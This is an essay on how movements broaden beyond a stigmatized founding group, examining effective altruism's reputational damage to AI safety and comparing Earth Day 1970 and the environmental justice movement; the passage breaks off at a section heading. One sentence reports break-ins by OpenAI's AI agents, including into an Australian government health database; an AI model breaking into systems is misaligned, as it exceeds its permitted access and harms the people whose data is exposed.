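# How movements broaden beyond a stigmatized founding group, and what this means for AI safety

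## Effective altruism's reputation and the problem it poses for AI safety

Most social movements begin with a fairly narrow group, the founding constituency, which supplies the first members, the first money and most of the ideas. When the wider public distrusts this group, good arguments are not enough, because many of the people the movement needs will not want to associate with its members. Broadening means gaining supporters, organizations or leaders from outside the founding constituency. American environmentalists, anti-smoking campaigners, opponents of nuclear weapons and opponents of abortion all tried to do this in the twentieth century, with quite different methods and quite different downsides.

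AI safety now has the same problem. The field works to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, and much of it concerns the catastrophic risk that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A large part of its early money, staff and ideas came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. EA's reputation has suffered serious damage several times since 2022, and people who want broad support for AI safety have to work out how much their own reputation has suffered as a result.

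### From bed nets to AI

*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces EA to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, by the philosopher Peter Singer (2026), restates the older moral argument behind EA: anyone who passed a child drowning in a shallow pond would wade in, even if it ruined their shoes, and people in rich countries are always in a similar position, because cheap interventions against malaria and malnutrition save children's lives. The remaining task was to find which charities saved the most lives per dollar, and the standard answer was something unglamorous, such as insecticide-treated bed nets.

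The same reasoning led some members to AI. EA ranks problems by how much is at stake, how few other people are working on them, and whether more work would help. Longtermists, an influential group within the movement, also count future people, so they see human extinction as the loss of everyone alive and everyone who might have lived later. On those premises, even a small chance that AI ends humanity matters enormously, and in the early 2010s almost nobody was working to reduce that risk. Many EA members reject the premises, but anyone who accepts them will put AI near the top of the list.

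The money came mainly from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, notes that it reportedly donated $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, years before ChatGPT. Jacob Davis, in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), put its grants for 2025 at roughly $840 million, of which nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risk, most of that to AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health has for many years received much more money than AI. Both can be right, since Robinson was describing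 the whole movement over many years and Davis's figures cover one grantmaker in one year. Still, a critic who says that EA's biggest funder has turned toward AI has good evidence.

Many EA adherents also took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they thought advanced AI could help humanity greatly or destroy it, as Nolan and Forlini describe. Anthropic is the hardest to separate clearly from EA. Time magazine found deep EA ties among its early employees and funders, according to Scribner. Scribner adds that neither the chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor the president, Daniela Amodei, has ever identified as an effective altruist. However, Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic.

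The field of AI safety drew on the ideas of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who described artificial general intelligence as a threat to human existence. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) summarizes other scholars' criticism that the field's ties to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism (a neighboring, largely online community that studies how to reason well) made it ideologically uniform and excluded outsiders. The paper also reports that the field has since widened, for instance into technical work on AI governance.

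Abi Olvera, who joined EA in 2017, writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) that AI safety now has its own training programs, that many recruits care about AI and not about EA, and that the two are becoming separate movements in practice. That seems right as a description of who is joining. The separation will not be obvious to outsiders, who see the same funder behind many of the organizations, some of the same names at the same few companies, and newspapers that use "effective altruist" and "AI doomer" almost interchangeably.

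### FTX, the OpenAI board and the Trump administration

FTX was one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges until November 2022, when it collapsed and could not return billions of dollars to its customers. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was EA's most famous donor. He had talked openly of getting rich in order to give the money away, and FTX's charitable fund had begun to finance longtermist projects, including AI safety, on a large scale. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The movement lost money it had been counting on, and critics could now argue that if only the total amount of good matters, stealing for a good cause is justified. EA's leaders rejected that reading, but they had held Bankman-Fried up as a model. eNCA dates the end of EA's steady growth to 2022. The controversy continued in 2026, when Manifund, an EA fundraising body, hired Caroline Ellison, who had run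 FTX's sister trading firm and had also been convicted of fraud. Jacobin reports that the hire caused considerable uproar.

On November 17, 2023, two weeks after the Bankman-Fried verdict, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors behind the decision had EA ties. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had sat on the board of an EA umbrella charity. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley gave up their seats. Many people in the industry saw the dismissal as an EA coup, although the board had not cited AI risk and a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not a dispute about product safety. This was arguably worse for AI safety than FTX, because Bankman-Fried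 was only a donor, while Toner and McCauley were overseeing an AI company, as safety advocates want somebody to do.

The Trump administration attacked effective altruism in September 2026, after Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had all called for slower development of advanced AI. President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Its head, Pete Hegseth, accused EA of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to strong-arm the military, and Under Secretary Emil Michael called the ideology dangerous. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, placed EA-linked organizations in a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for regulation. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described a campaign that cast effective altruists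 as the enemy, and eNCA mentions a White House memo that accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", a reference to its interest in animal welfare. Nolan and Forlini say the administration feared losing ground to China and feared that a slowdown would sink a stock market that AI shares had lifted.

Critics on the left joined the criticism that autumn for their own reasons. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, presented EA as a philosophy that Silicon Valley's elite embraced because it justified their hoarding of wealth. Davis argued in Jacobin that AI safety money mostly supports a small, privileged subculture around the tech industry. So AI safety cannot escape its association with EA simply by finding allies in the Democratic Party.

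Effective altruists say their movement has recovered. "We're on an up right now," Robinson told eNCA, citing attendance at EA's New York conference in October 2026 and describing the scrutiny as a chance to explain EA to people who had become curious. Singer went further, contrasting Trump's poor approval ratings with The Economist's finding that most people who are familiar with EA's principles support them. Both claims may well be true, but conference attendance measures how active the founding group is. A more active EA does not by itself bring other people into AI safety, and it could even make EA and AI safety harder to tell apart.

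### How the stigma could spread

Stigma by association is distrust that spreads from a group to the causes and people linked with it. It could plausibly spread from EA to AI safety in three ways. Audiences may discount a warning because of who presents it, but only if they already know and dislike EA. Potential allies may keep their distance to protect their own reputations, which requires only that a few dozen politicians, pastors or union officials know about EA. Opponents can also use EA as a label to dismiss a claim without answering it, and this works even on people who have never heard of EA.

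Few Americans know what effective altruism (EA) is. When YouGov reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with it, *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* responded with an earlier survey of 6,130 people, in which 19% claimed to have heard of EA but only 2.6% passed the strictest checks. Rethink Priorities, a research group with close EA ties, surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025 and asked those who claimed to understand the term to explain it. About 12% claimed to know it, but only one or two percent did. In the same survey, 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had invented as a control. FTX did not change the picture much, since most Americans who know of the exchange (16% in the same survey) don't know it was connected to EA.

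The few people who do know EA show signs of discounting it. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 65% to 70% of them were positive and 20% to 28% negative, and those who had also heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, against 5.6 from those who had not. That gap is sizable, but it does not prove that FTX caused it, because people who follow financial news may differ in other ways. The group is also tiny, at 1% of 5,600 respondents, or 56 people. Attitudes did not reliably differ from those in the previous round, in 2024. *Pulse 2024* reported a relatively greater share of negative views among the people who most clearly knew EA. The method may explain part of this, because it counted anyone who explained EA by mentioning FTX as clearly aware of it, which would tend to put people with a bad impression into that group.

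So the general public is not currently taking AI warnings less seriously because of EA, though it may be doing so for another reason. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that in a September 2026 poll for Politico, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction sincerely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. That suspicion concerns company executives, so a movement that tried to distance itself from EA by making executives its spokespeople would take on a different credibility problem.

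Avoidance is harder to measure, and the evidence for it is anecdotal. Olvera writes that many people who do this work would rather not have the "AI safety" label, let alone the EA one, and that much of EA kept quiet while the administration attacked it. Dario Amodei, whom many regard as an early EA figure, now keeps his distance from the movement, and some organizations have dropped EA from their names or descriptions. Some of this would have happened anyway as the field grew and drew in people who never belonged to EA. The most damaging cases leave no trace. For example, a senator's aide who decides against a meeting does not announce it, and public polls would not detect it.

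If anything, EA's obscurity makes it easier to label, because whoever describes an unknown group first faces no competing description. Rethink Priorities read a short, friendly description of EA, which led with evidence and charities, to respondents who did not know it, and 57% responded positively, 36% neutrally and 7% negatively. A hostile description such as "shrimp over families" would presumably get a different response. Positive reactions had already fallen slightly since 2024, most of all among Republicans, 50% of whom liked the description, compared with 67% of Democrats. EA is also badly placed to respond to critics because it has no leader or spokesperson. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can defended this to eNCA but conceded that "sometimes the story doesn't get told."

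### Why rising concern does not settle it

One objection to this worry about reputation is that the public has come round to the AI safety view anyway. In the Politico poll, 17% said it was almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, for a total of 63%. The total was 70% among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% among Trump voters. Respondents preferred pausing development to continuing it by 48% to 31%. Other polls that autumn had similar results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) described similar unease in a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC.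 Nolan and Forlini cite the 63% figure and suggest that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign.

The poll was taken too early to support that inference. The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 people on September 13–15, the same days on which officials began to attack EA by name. The poll therefore measured opinion at the start of the campaign and cannot show how the campaign changed it.

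The polls also don't show what opinion would have been without the stigma. Many things were raising concern in 2026. The heads of the leading companies were asking for a slowdown, and Singer lists break-ins by OpenAI's own AI agents, including one at an Australian government health database. Concern may have risen less than it would have if people had trusted the messengers more.

A bigger reason for caution is that people can worry about AI without making it a priority. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026, in which 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A bad reputation would do the most harm when somebody tries to turn that worry into votes, laws and organizations, because people then decide whom to follow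 and associate with. Party differences could also grow. Days after the attacks began, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). A single poll cannot show whether the attacks had anything to do with that gap.

An experiment could test directly whether people discount warnings about AI when they come from EA. Researchers would show randomly assigned groups the same warning, attributed to an EA organization for some and to a neutral body for others, and compare how many people believe it. Showing a further group the administration's description of EA as well would test the effect of that label. Separate polls about AI and about EA cannot measure either effect.

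### Other movements, other stigmas

A financial scandal is an odd stigma for a movement to have. It concerns what particular people did, a court can establish the facts, and memory fades. The share of US adults who had heard of FTX fell by three percentage points between the 2024 and 2025 surveys by Rethink Priorities. The movements that offer the best comparisons with AI safety had troubles of other kinds:

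- Elitism is a complaint about who the members are. Critics of American environmental organizations made it about their white, middle-class staff and boards.
- Moralism is a complaint that campaigners want to police other people's habits, as the early opponents of tobacco did.
- Suspected disloyalty is a charge about motives. Opponents of the nuclear freeze in the 1980s said that it served Moscow, and a denial does little against a charge like that.
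- Sectarian identity means that the cause seems to belong to one faith. Many American Protestants once saw opposition to abortion as a Catholic matter.
- Coercion is a charge about what a movement did to the people it meant to help, and it was the gravest one against population control.

EA in 2026 faces several of these charges at once. According to a 2024 survey that Nolan and Forlini cite, its members are about 69% male, 75% white and 70% left-leaning, with an average age of 32, which makes it easy to accuse EA of elitism. Hegseth's complaint about sanctimony is a charge of moralism. "Americanism, not effective altruism" is a charge of disloyalty, and the New York Post treats EA as a sect by calling it a "wacky cult." Of these charges, coercion fits EA least well. The historical cases are more useful for understanding the attacks of 2026 than the damage from FTX, because none of those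 movements had its best-known donor commit fraud.

The cases differ in period, size and subject, so a comparison has to put the same questions to each:

1. What was the stigma, and who held it? Distrust among voters calls for a different response from distrust among potential partners.
2. What did the movement change? It might be the people who speak, the people who decide, the demand, or the frame, meaning the account of what is wrong, who is responsible and what should be done.
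3. Who joined? New organizations and leaders from outside the founding constituency count for more here than a better poll number.
4. What was gained, in laws, policies or lasting organizations, and would it have come without the change?
5. What was lost? Newcomers bring their own priorities, and a movement can grow while its original goal shrinks to one item among many. For AI safety that would mean a large coalition on jobs, children and data centers in which few members work on catastrophic risk.

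## Recruiting a mass base through local organizers: Earth Day 1970

The first Earth Day, on April 22, 1970, brought lectures, marches and cleanups to thousands of American towns. By the usual estimate, 20 million people took part, far more than belonged to any conservation group. These groups had protected wildlife and wilderness for decades, but they did little to organize the day. A senator, a small staff in their twenties and tens of thousands of local volunteers did the recruiting, and the volunteers mostly decided what the day should be about.

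### Hunters, hikers and birdwatchers

The conservation movement of the early 1950s was so scattered that one sympathetic political scientist doubted whether "movement" was the right word. According to *The Prehistory of Earth Day*, the opening chapter of a book by the environmental historian Adam Rome, the biggest groups were for people who hunted and fished, and smaller ones focused on birds, wildflowers, soil, parks or wilderness. In 1950 the National Audubon Society had 17,000 members, almost all in the East. The Sierra Club had 7,000, mostly in California, and applicants needed the endorsement of two members. The National Wildlife Federation claimed about two million hunters and anglers through local clubs by 1960, but individuals could not join directly until 1961.

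These groups had formed to protect particular animals and places, and their methods suited that job. Audubon's founders wanted to stop hunters from killing birds for their feathers, so the society set up sanctuaries. These kept out hunters but could not keep out DDT, a pesticide that spreads far beyond the fields where farmers spray it. Audubon's staff began warning about DDT right after the Second World War, but the board did not want to fight the Department of Agriculture and the chemical industry, and the society did not oppose the pesticide until 1967. City air was even further from the members' interests. No conservation organization fought air pollution in 1950, and in the 1960s the work fell largely to local groups such as Stamp Out Smog in Los Angeles. The air inside factories got even less attention, presumably because people joined these groups to protect the places where they spent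 their free time.

*Give Earth a Chance* (Rome, 2003) also records the charge that conservationists were elitist. This was a milder stigma than effective altruism's, since hardly anybody thought conservationists were dangerous. Their main problem was that factory workers and mothers in smoggy suburbs had little reason to think the cause concerned them.

Some of the older groups were already changing. By 1970 Audubon and the Sierra Club each had more than 100,000 members, and in fall 1969 the Sierra Club's board made "environmental survival" a priority. Outside the old groups, the League of Women Voters had been campaigning for clean water since 1956, and New York's Citizens for Clean Air had over 20,000 members, about three-quarters of them women. Many potential recruits were therefore already active, but they saw themselves as working on smog, sewage or a particular lake. Denis Hayes, who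 ran the national Earth Day office, recalled in The Daily Climate's *How Earth Day gave birth to environmental movement* that Audubon's president had asked him, "What the hell does clean air have to do with birds?" The anecdote is a little unfair to Audubon, which by 1969 officially cared about "the total environment".

### From teach-in to Earth Day

Gaylord Nelson, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, had been trying since 1963 to get Congress to act on pollution, with almost no success. In 1969 he went to see the damage from an oil spill off Santa Barbara, and on the flight back he read about campus teach-ins against the Vietnam War, according to The Allegheny Front's *How a Rag-Tag Crew of Hippies, Housewives and Politicians Created Earth Day* (2015). That September he promised a nationwide teach-in on the environment for the following spring.

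Fred Dutton, a veteran Democratic operative, advised Nelson to run the teach-in from Washington and to pick organizers at 40 institutions. Nelson declined. According to Rome on the history blog Process History, he had concluded that the teach-in could not be an extension of his will. He shared the chairmanship with Paul McCloskey, a Republican congressman, and hired a few young activists to coordinate. EBSCO's *First Earth Day Is Celebrated* puts the national office's spending at $125,000.

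Hayes was 25 and in his first semester at Harvard's Kennedy School when he flew to Washington for a fifteen-minute courtesy meeting with Nelson, hoping to organize Earth Day at Harvard. They talked for over two hours, and Hayes went home in charge of organizing it in Boston. A few days later, Nelson's chief of staff asked him to drop out and organize it nationally. His colleagues came from the antiwar, civil rights and feminist movements, and only one had any environmental experience, according to Rome in *The History of Earth Day* (Curwood, 2026).

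In the first week of January 1970, the office sent regional organizers to colleges. Hayes recalled that they came back within a week or two and said they had made no headway because activist students did not care. So the staff went through the mail prompted by press coverage of Nelson's speeches. Most of it came from college-educated women aged 25 to 35, with young children and one household wage, who wanted to know how to help. The office began sending its organizers to community organizations and civic groups instead.

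Hayes's story needs some correction. Rome found that the number of student environmental groups grew rapidly in fall 1969 and that the national office relied on these groups. He also cites a November report in The New York Times that the environment might soon overtake Vietnam as the top campus issue. Both accounts can be true if Hayes's organizers, veterans of other movements, mostly approached committed activists like themselves and were turned down, while plenty of other students were interested. Many in the New Left, the radical student movement of the 1960s, saw the environment as a diversion.

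The name changed that same month. The staff thought "teach-in" sounded too academic, and the advertising writer Julian Koenig suggested "Earth Day," among other names. The new name first appeared in a full-page advertisement in The New York Times on January 18. That was at most two and a half weeks after the organizers had set out, so the letters from mothers may have supported a change that was already under way. Nelson did not object to dropping "teach-in," his name for the event.

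After that the national office worked mainly as a mailing operation. It placed notices in newspapers and magazines and sent newsletters to people who wrote in, eventually building a list of about 60,000 names. It left local organizers to decide what counted as an environmental issue, whether to invite speakers from industry, whose money to take, and whether to hold a lesson or a protest. *When Earth Moved* (2013), an essay by the journalist Nicholas Lemann, notes that the staff also chose not to hold a main event such as a march on Washington.

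### Who took part

More than 12,000 events took place, with more than 35,000 speakers. In Albuquerque, about 300 people followed a horseback rider and a mariachi band through one of the city's poorest neighborhoods to a sewage plant. Students in Springfield, Illinois, held a funeral for the earth, then took petitions against pollution to the state capitol. New York closed part of Fifth Avenue to cars. These examples come from the University at Buffalo (2020), where Rome teaches. According to the same account, about 11,500 schools, colleges and universities held events, compared with hundreds of community celebrations. Many of the 20 million participants must have been pupils whose teachers had set aside the day. Hayes himself describes the 20 million figure as an estimate that became accepted wisdom.

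The United Auto Workers (UAW) was the most surprising backer, since its members built the cars that caused much of the smog. The union's president, Walter Reuther, pledged the first $2,000 in a December 1969 letter to Nelson, and the union then printed the newsletters and paid the postage, even for material that attacked cars. In Truthout's *Earth Day, Labor and Me*, Hayes says, "Without the UAW, the first Earth Day would have likely flopped!" Reuther also meant to make pollution an issue in bargaining with the car companies, but he died in a plane crash a few weeks after Earth Day. The union's help clearly mattered to the national office, but it doesn't show how many auto workers turned up.

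Women organized many of the community events, often together with young professionals such as doctors, lawyers and planners. Unlike the older conservationists, the women usually worried about their children's health or about losing a nearby field to housing. They were closer to the old membership in class and race. The Macmillan chapter describes the women active in the cause as overwhelmingly white, well educated and mostly married to professional or white-collar men. Earth Day therefore broadened the movement a great deal by age, sex and subject, but much less by income or race, and communities of color remained largely outside the national organizations.

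Congress took the day off, and two-thirds of its members, Republicans as well as Democrats, spoke at Earth Day events. This was long before the parties divided over the environment, so politicians of either party could take part without annoying their own voters.

### The charge of distraction

Some people hoped the environment would unite a divided country, but some on the left feared that a cause everyone could agree on might draw attention from the war, racism and poverty. The list of speakers gave them some reason to worry, because Hayes's office wanted people of all political persuasions and invited business leaders and conservative officials.

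The organizers replied that they were fighting the same enemy. One called pollution and the Vietnam War symptoms of misplaced priorities and blamed both on a system in which individuals had lost control of their lives. Hayes told the crowd in Washington that the politicians and businessmen joining in did not know what they were getting into: "They are talking about filters on smokestacks while we are challenging corporate irresponsibility." Some local groups connected the causes in practice. At the University of Wisconsin, for example, students worked on both Madison's water and the American military's use of defoliants in Vietnam.

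This honestly described what the organizers believed, but it was wrong as a forecast. Most of the 20 million participants had not joined to challenge capitalism, and Rome concludes that the hope for a truly radical movement was not fulfilled. The laws that followed dealt more with pollution controls, such as smokestack filters, than with changing the economic system.

The fear about the war also proved wrong, at least in the short run. Days after Earth Day, Nixon sent troops into Cambodia and National Guardsmen killed four students at Kent State University. By Hayes's account, the environment then vanished from public attention. The charge about race holds up better, because when a campaign lets volunteers choose the issues, its priorities depend on who volunteers.

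Critics have also called Earth Day an empty gesture. In a 2002 book quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019), Nelson replied that he had never expected one day of demonstrations to persuade people and had wanted a continuing national campaign.

### What Earth Day caused and what was coming anyway

The years after Earth Day brought the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Clean Air Act in 1970, the Clean Water Act in 1972 and the Endangered Species Act in 1973. It is tempting to credit all of this to the crowds, but a lot was already under way:

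- Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act on New Year's Day 1970, almost four months before Earth Day.
- Lyndon Johnson had signed nearly 300 conservation and beautification measures in the 1960s, and these made clean air and water a federal responsibility.
- Sierra Club membership tripled between 1965 and 1970, and magazine coverage of the environment had more than quadrupled in about a decade.
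- The Natural Resources Defense Council, now one of the best-known environmental groups, was already a month old on Earth Day.

Rome accordingly calls the demonstrations "as much a culmination as a beginning".

The best story of Earth Day directly affecting policy is about the EPA. Years later, Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman told Hayes over dinner that the president had watched the crowds on television, seen his Republican rival John Lindsay addressing the one in New York, and decided that he had to get involved somehow. This is secondhand and rather flattering to Hayes. Even if it is accurate, the plan Ehrlichman suggested already existed, and came from a commission on government organization. Rome argues in The Allegheny Front that the laws probably would not have passed without Earth Day, or at least not so quickly and with so little controversy. The weaker claim seems right, because Congress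 had been moving toward stronger pollution laws for years and Earth Day made it much harder for anyone to vote against them.

The case for a direct effect is stronger for organizations. Newspapers assigned environmental reporters, universities started environmental studies programs, and activists opened ecology centers that ran some of the country's first recycling programs. The national office became a lobbying group, Environmental Action. Process History describes the organizing as leadership training, and Rome, who interviewed dozens of local organizers for his book, was struck by how many were still involved decades later. His interviews can't show what share of organizers stayed involved, since those who did are easier to find than those who left.

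### Rain on April 22

The economists Hungerman and Moorthy (2023), in *Every Day Is Earth Day*, found a clever way around part of this problem. A town with a big Earth Day was probably greener to begin with, so comparing towns with large and small events proves little. Rain, however, fell on green and indifferent towns alike. If people from places where it rained on April 22, 1970 cared less about the environment years later, the spoiled event is a plausible reason. The basic equation is

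*outcome = φ × rain on April 22, 1970 + controls + region and year effects + error*

where φ is the effect they want to estimate. In most versions "rain" means the difference from that place's normal rainfall for the date. The method works only if the weather that day was unrelated to anything else that shaped later attitudes, and the authors found no significant relation between the rain and local characteristics in the 1970 census.

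The data on attitudes came from the General Social Survey, which asked Americans between 1977 and 1993 whether the country spent too little, too much or about the right amount on the environment. Among people who were under 20 on Earth Day, a one-standard-deviation increase in rain that day, roughly 4 millimeters, raised opposition to environmental spending by 0.08 standard deviations. The effect was strongest for children of school age. For adults and children together, it disappeared with the full set of controls. In about 500 placebo regressions using rain from other April days between 1968 and 1990, only one or two percent gave a larger estimate for the under-20 group.

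They also looked at pollution and health. The same amount of extra rain, measured in standard deviations, was associated with 0.086 standard deviations more carbon monoxide in local air over the following two decades, and a 0.13 standard deviation rise in the share of babies born with congenital abnormalities. The carbon monoxide result is fairly weak, with a p-value of 0.16 with full controls (0.08 by the placebo method). The result for babies is statistically stronger but harder to believe, because the effect is larger than the effect on the pollution that is supposed to help explain it, and they found no reliable effect on birth weight.

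The evidence that rain reduced attendance is the weakest part of the argument. It comes mainly from a 1973 survey of about 1,300 young adults, of whom only 48 reported joining a demonstration in 1970. In several versions of the estimate, 4 millimeters of rain cut participation by a little under one percentage point, but the baseline version shows no effect. The attendance effect also looks too small to explain the effect on attitudes. If rain affected attitudes only by keeping people at home, dividing the attitude estimate by the attendance estimate implies that taking part moved a person about four points on a scale from one to three, where the largest possible move is two. The survey probably missed most participants, because few people would call a school litter pickup a demonstration and because it covered people already in their twenties. Rain may also have affected attitudes in other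 ways, by shortening events or reducing local press coverage. Alternatively, the attitude estimate may be too high.

Even so, this is better evidence than most movements have about the effects of their major events. It suggests that local events had lasting effects on children who were in school at the time. It leaves out any benefit from national laws, because those reached rainy and dry towns alike. It can't show whether the organizers' freedom to choose their own issues made a difference, because organizers everywhere had it.

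### What local control gained and what it cost

The closest thing to a test of that question is the twentieth anniversary, which Rome (2014) compares with the original in *The Genius of Earth Day*. Hayes also ran Earth Day 1990, this time with $3 million, focus groups, a slogan and advertising consultants. Turnout in many big cities was far higher than in 1970, and many national environmental groups soon had record membership. But no second wave of laws followed, and the young people Earth Day 1990 inspired mostly joined existing organizations. Rome thinks the difference was ownership. The 1970 organizers resembled small-business owners, who had to work everything out for themselves, while the 1990 organizers were more like franchise managers carrying out somebody else's plan.

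I find the argument about organizers more convincing than the one about laws.

By 1990 Congress had already dealt with the most visible kinds of pollution, and an anniversary could not surprise politicians as the original had. The two events, twenty years apart, also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of local control. The effect on recruitment is easier to see, because a mother worried about smog and an angler worried about detergent foam could each run an Earth Day about their own concern without first adopting the Sierra Club's interests.

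The drawback was that participants went home without a common program. Some were ready to lobby for pollution laws, some wanted to consume less, and some wanted a different economic system. The movement could tolerate this in 1970 because legislators had been working on pollution bills for years, and almost any local complaint added to the pressure to pass them. AI safety could not count on this, because a local campaign about electricity bills would not add to the pressure for laws on catastrophic risk in the same way.

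Hayes's office became more directive after Earth Day. In fall 1970 it spent about $50,000 on a campaign against a "Dirty Dozen" of congressmen with poor environmental records, and seven of them lost. Hayes credits the campaign with frightening Congress into passing the Clean Air Act almost unanimously. The dates only partly support him, since the House had passed its version in June and the Senate in September, before the November election. But the choice of targets shows that the local groups were useful in election campaigns. The office picked close races with an important local environmental issue, and only in districts that already had a strong Earth Day organization.

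## Sharing decisions with new constituencies: the environmental justice challenge

The national environmental organizations gained hundreds of thousands of members in the two decades after Earth Day, but their staffs, boards and priorities changed much less. Gerry Stover, a Black recruiter, put the minority share of the leading groups' lawyers, scientists, lobbyists and other professionals at 2% in the Los Angeles Times' *Race, Poverty Issues Grow Among Environmentalists* (April 1990). The environmental justice movement, which fights the concentration of pollution in poor and nonwhite neighborhoods, grew up largely outside these groups and then demanded a say in what they did.

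### Warren County and the waste study

In 1978 a waste hauler illegally dumped oil containing PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals, along more than 200 miles of North Carolina roadsides. The state decided to bury the contaminated soil in Warren County, which was rural, poor and mostly Black. Black and white residents, worried mainly about groundwater and property values, fought the landfill in hearings and in court and lost. They then turned to Black churches and civil rights organizers, who had experience with civil disobedience. For about six weeks in the fall of 1982, protesters lay down in front of the dump trucks and police made more than 500 arrests, but the state still filled the landfill.

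The protest did get other people to look for a pattern. Walter Fauntroy, the District of Columbia's delegate to Congress and one of those arrested, asked Congress's auditors to study hazardous waste landfills in the Southeast. They found four that were not part of an industrial plant, including the new one in Warren County, and three of the four were in mostly Black communities. This suggested a pattern, but four landfills are too few to prove much. In 1987 the United Church of Christ's Commission for Racial Justice, which had helped organize the protests, published a national study.

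*Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* used the 1980 census to compare the residents of ZIP codes with and without the country's 415 commercial hazardous waste facilities. Minorities made up an average of 12% of the population in ZIP codes without a facility, 24% in those with one, and 38% in those with two or more or with one of the five largest landfills. Race predicted the facilities' locations better than household income, home values or the amount of hazardous waste that local industry produced.

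ZIP codes are large, so the study could not show who lived closest to a facility. It also covered only one point in time, so it could not show whether companies picked minority neighborhoods or minorities moved to cheap housing near existing plants. In 1994 a team led by the sociologist Douglas Anderton repeated the comparison with census tracts, which are usually smaller, and found no consistent racial difference. In a 2007 study for the church, Robert Bullard and others counted people within about two miles of a facility and found that 56% were people of color, compared with 30% elsewhere. The disparity looks real, though its causes are harder to establish.

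### What the 1990 letter asked for

Richard Moore directed the SouthWest Organizing Project (SWOP), an Albuquerque group that registered voters and organized polluted neighborhoods. He told the magazine High Country News that the big environmental groups had shown no interest in cleaning up these neighborhoods and did not consider the work environmental. Earth Day organizers had also told him that uranium mining, tainted groundwater and sewage odors weren't relevant to their event, even though a march in Albuquerque on the first Earth Day had ended at a sewage plant.

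On March 16, 1990, the Southwest Organizing Project (1990) wrote to the "Group of Ten," the leading national environmental organizations. About 100 people signed, including clergy, tribal leaders, union activists and professors. Their main charge was that the ten often claimed to represent communities of color but were not accountable to them, and they gave cases:

- The Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society had backed the law creating El Malpais National Monument in New Mexico, which took in 13,000 acres that Acoma Pueblo regarded as ancestral land.
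- The National Audubon Society and the Nature Conservancy opposed sheep grazing on two wildlife areas by a Chicano-run business in one of the poorest parts of the country.
- The National Wildlife Federation had taken part in debt-for-nature swaps, in which a poor country hands over land to conservation groups and creditors cancel some of its debt. The signers doubted that this served the people living on the land.

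In all three cases conservationists protected land, as their members presumably wanted, while other people suffered the consequences. The signers made a similar complaint about pollution control, writing that environmentalists were shutting down industries that employed working people, and that those people were "never full participants in the decision-making."

The signers gave less evidence for their charge about industry money. They named Exxon, Dow Chemical, Waste Management and other corporate donors and argued that nobody accountable to such companies could represent the people those companies had harmed. The worry about incentives is reasonable, but the signers did not identify a decision that a donor changed. They also blamed the lack of people of color among executives and board members on a history of "racist and exclusionary practices."

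The signers made three demands. The groups were to stop operating in communities of color within 60 days and not resume until leaders from those communities made up 35–40% of their entire staff, at all levels. They were to provide a list of their nonwhite employees with tenure, salary range and job type. And they were to stop raising money in those communities until they had met with representatives chosen by the signers.

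Many environmentalists took this as a request to be included. Years later, Michael Leon Guerrero, who had been on SWOP's staff in 1990, objected in *Letter of intent* that the signers had instead called on environmentalists to join a broader struggle for economic, social and environmental justice. Moore's definition of the environment, which included people's homes, workplaces, schools and places of worship, fits this account. SWOP wanted to change who decided what counted as an environmental issue, and inclusion would have left that decision with the Sierra Club.

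The misreading arose partly because the letter's complaints were mostly about power, but its most specific demand was about hiring. A group could have met the 40% target and still backed El Malpais. A second letter that May was better designed. The Southwest Network for Environmental & Economic Justice (1990), a new alliance with Moore on its council, wrote to Greenpeace and other organizations, several of which it already counted as allies. It recommended that people of color make up half of the staff and board within a year, but added that they should answer to the interests of their communities and not be "mere token members." It also asked for a permanent arrangement for grassroots groups to take part in decisions about programs, jobs and fundraising.

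### The summit and the replies

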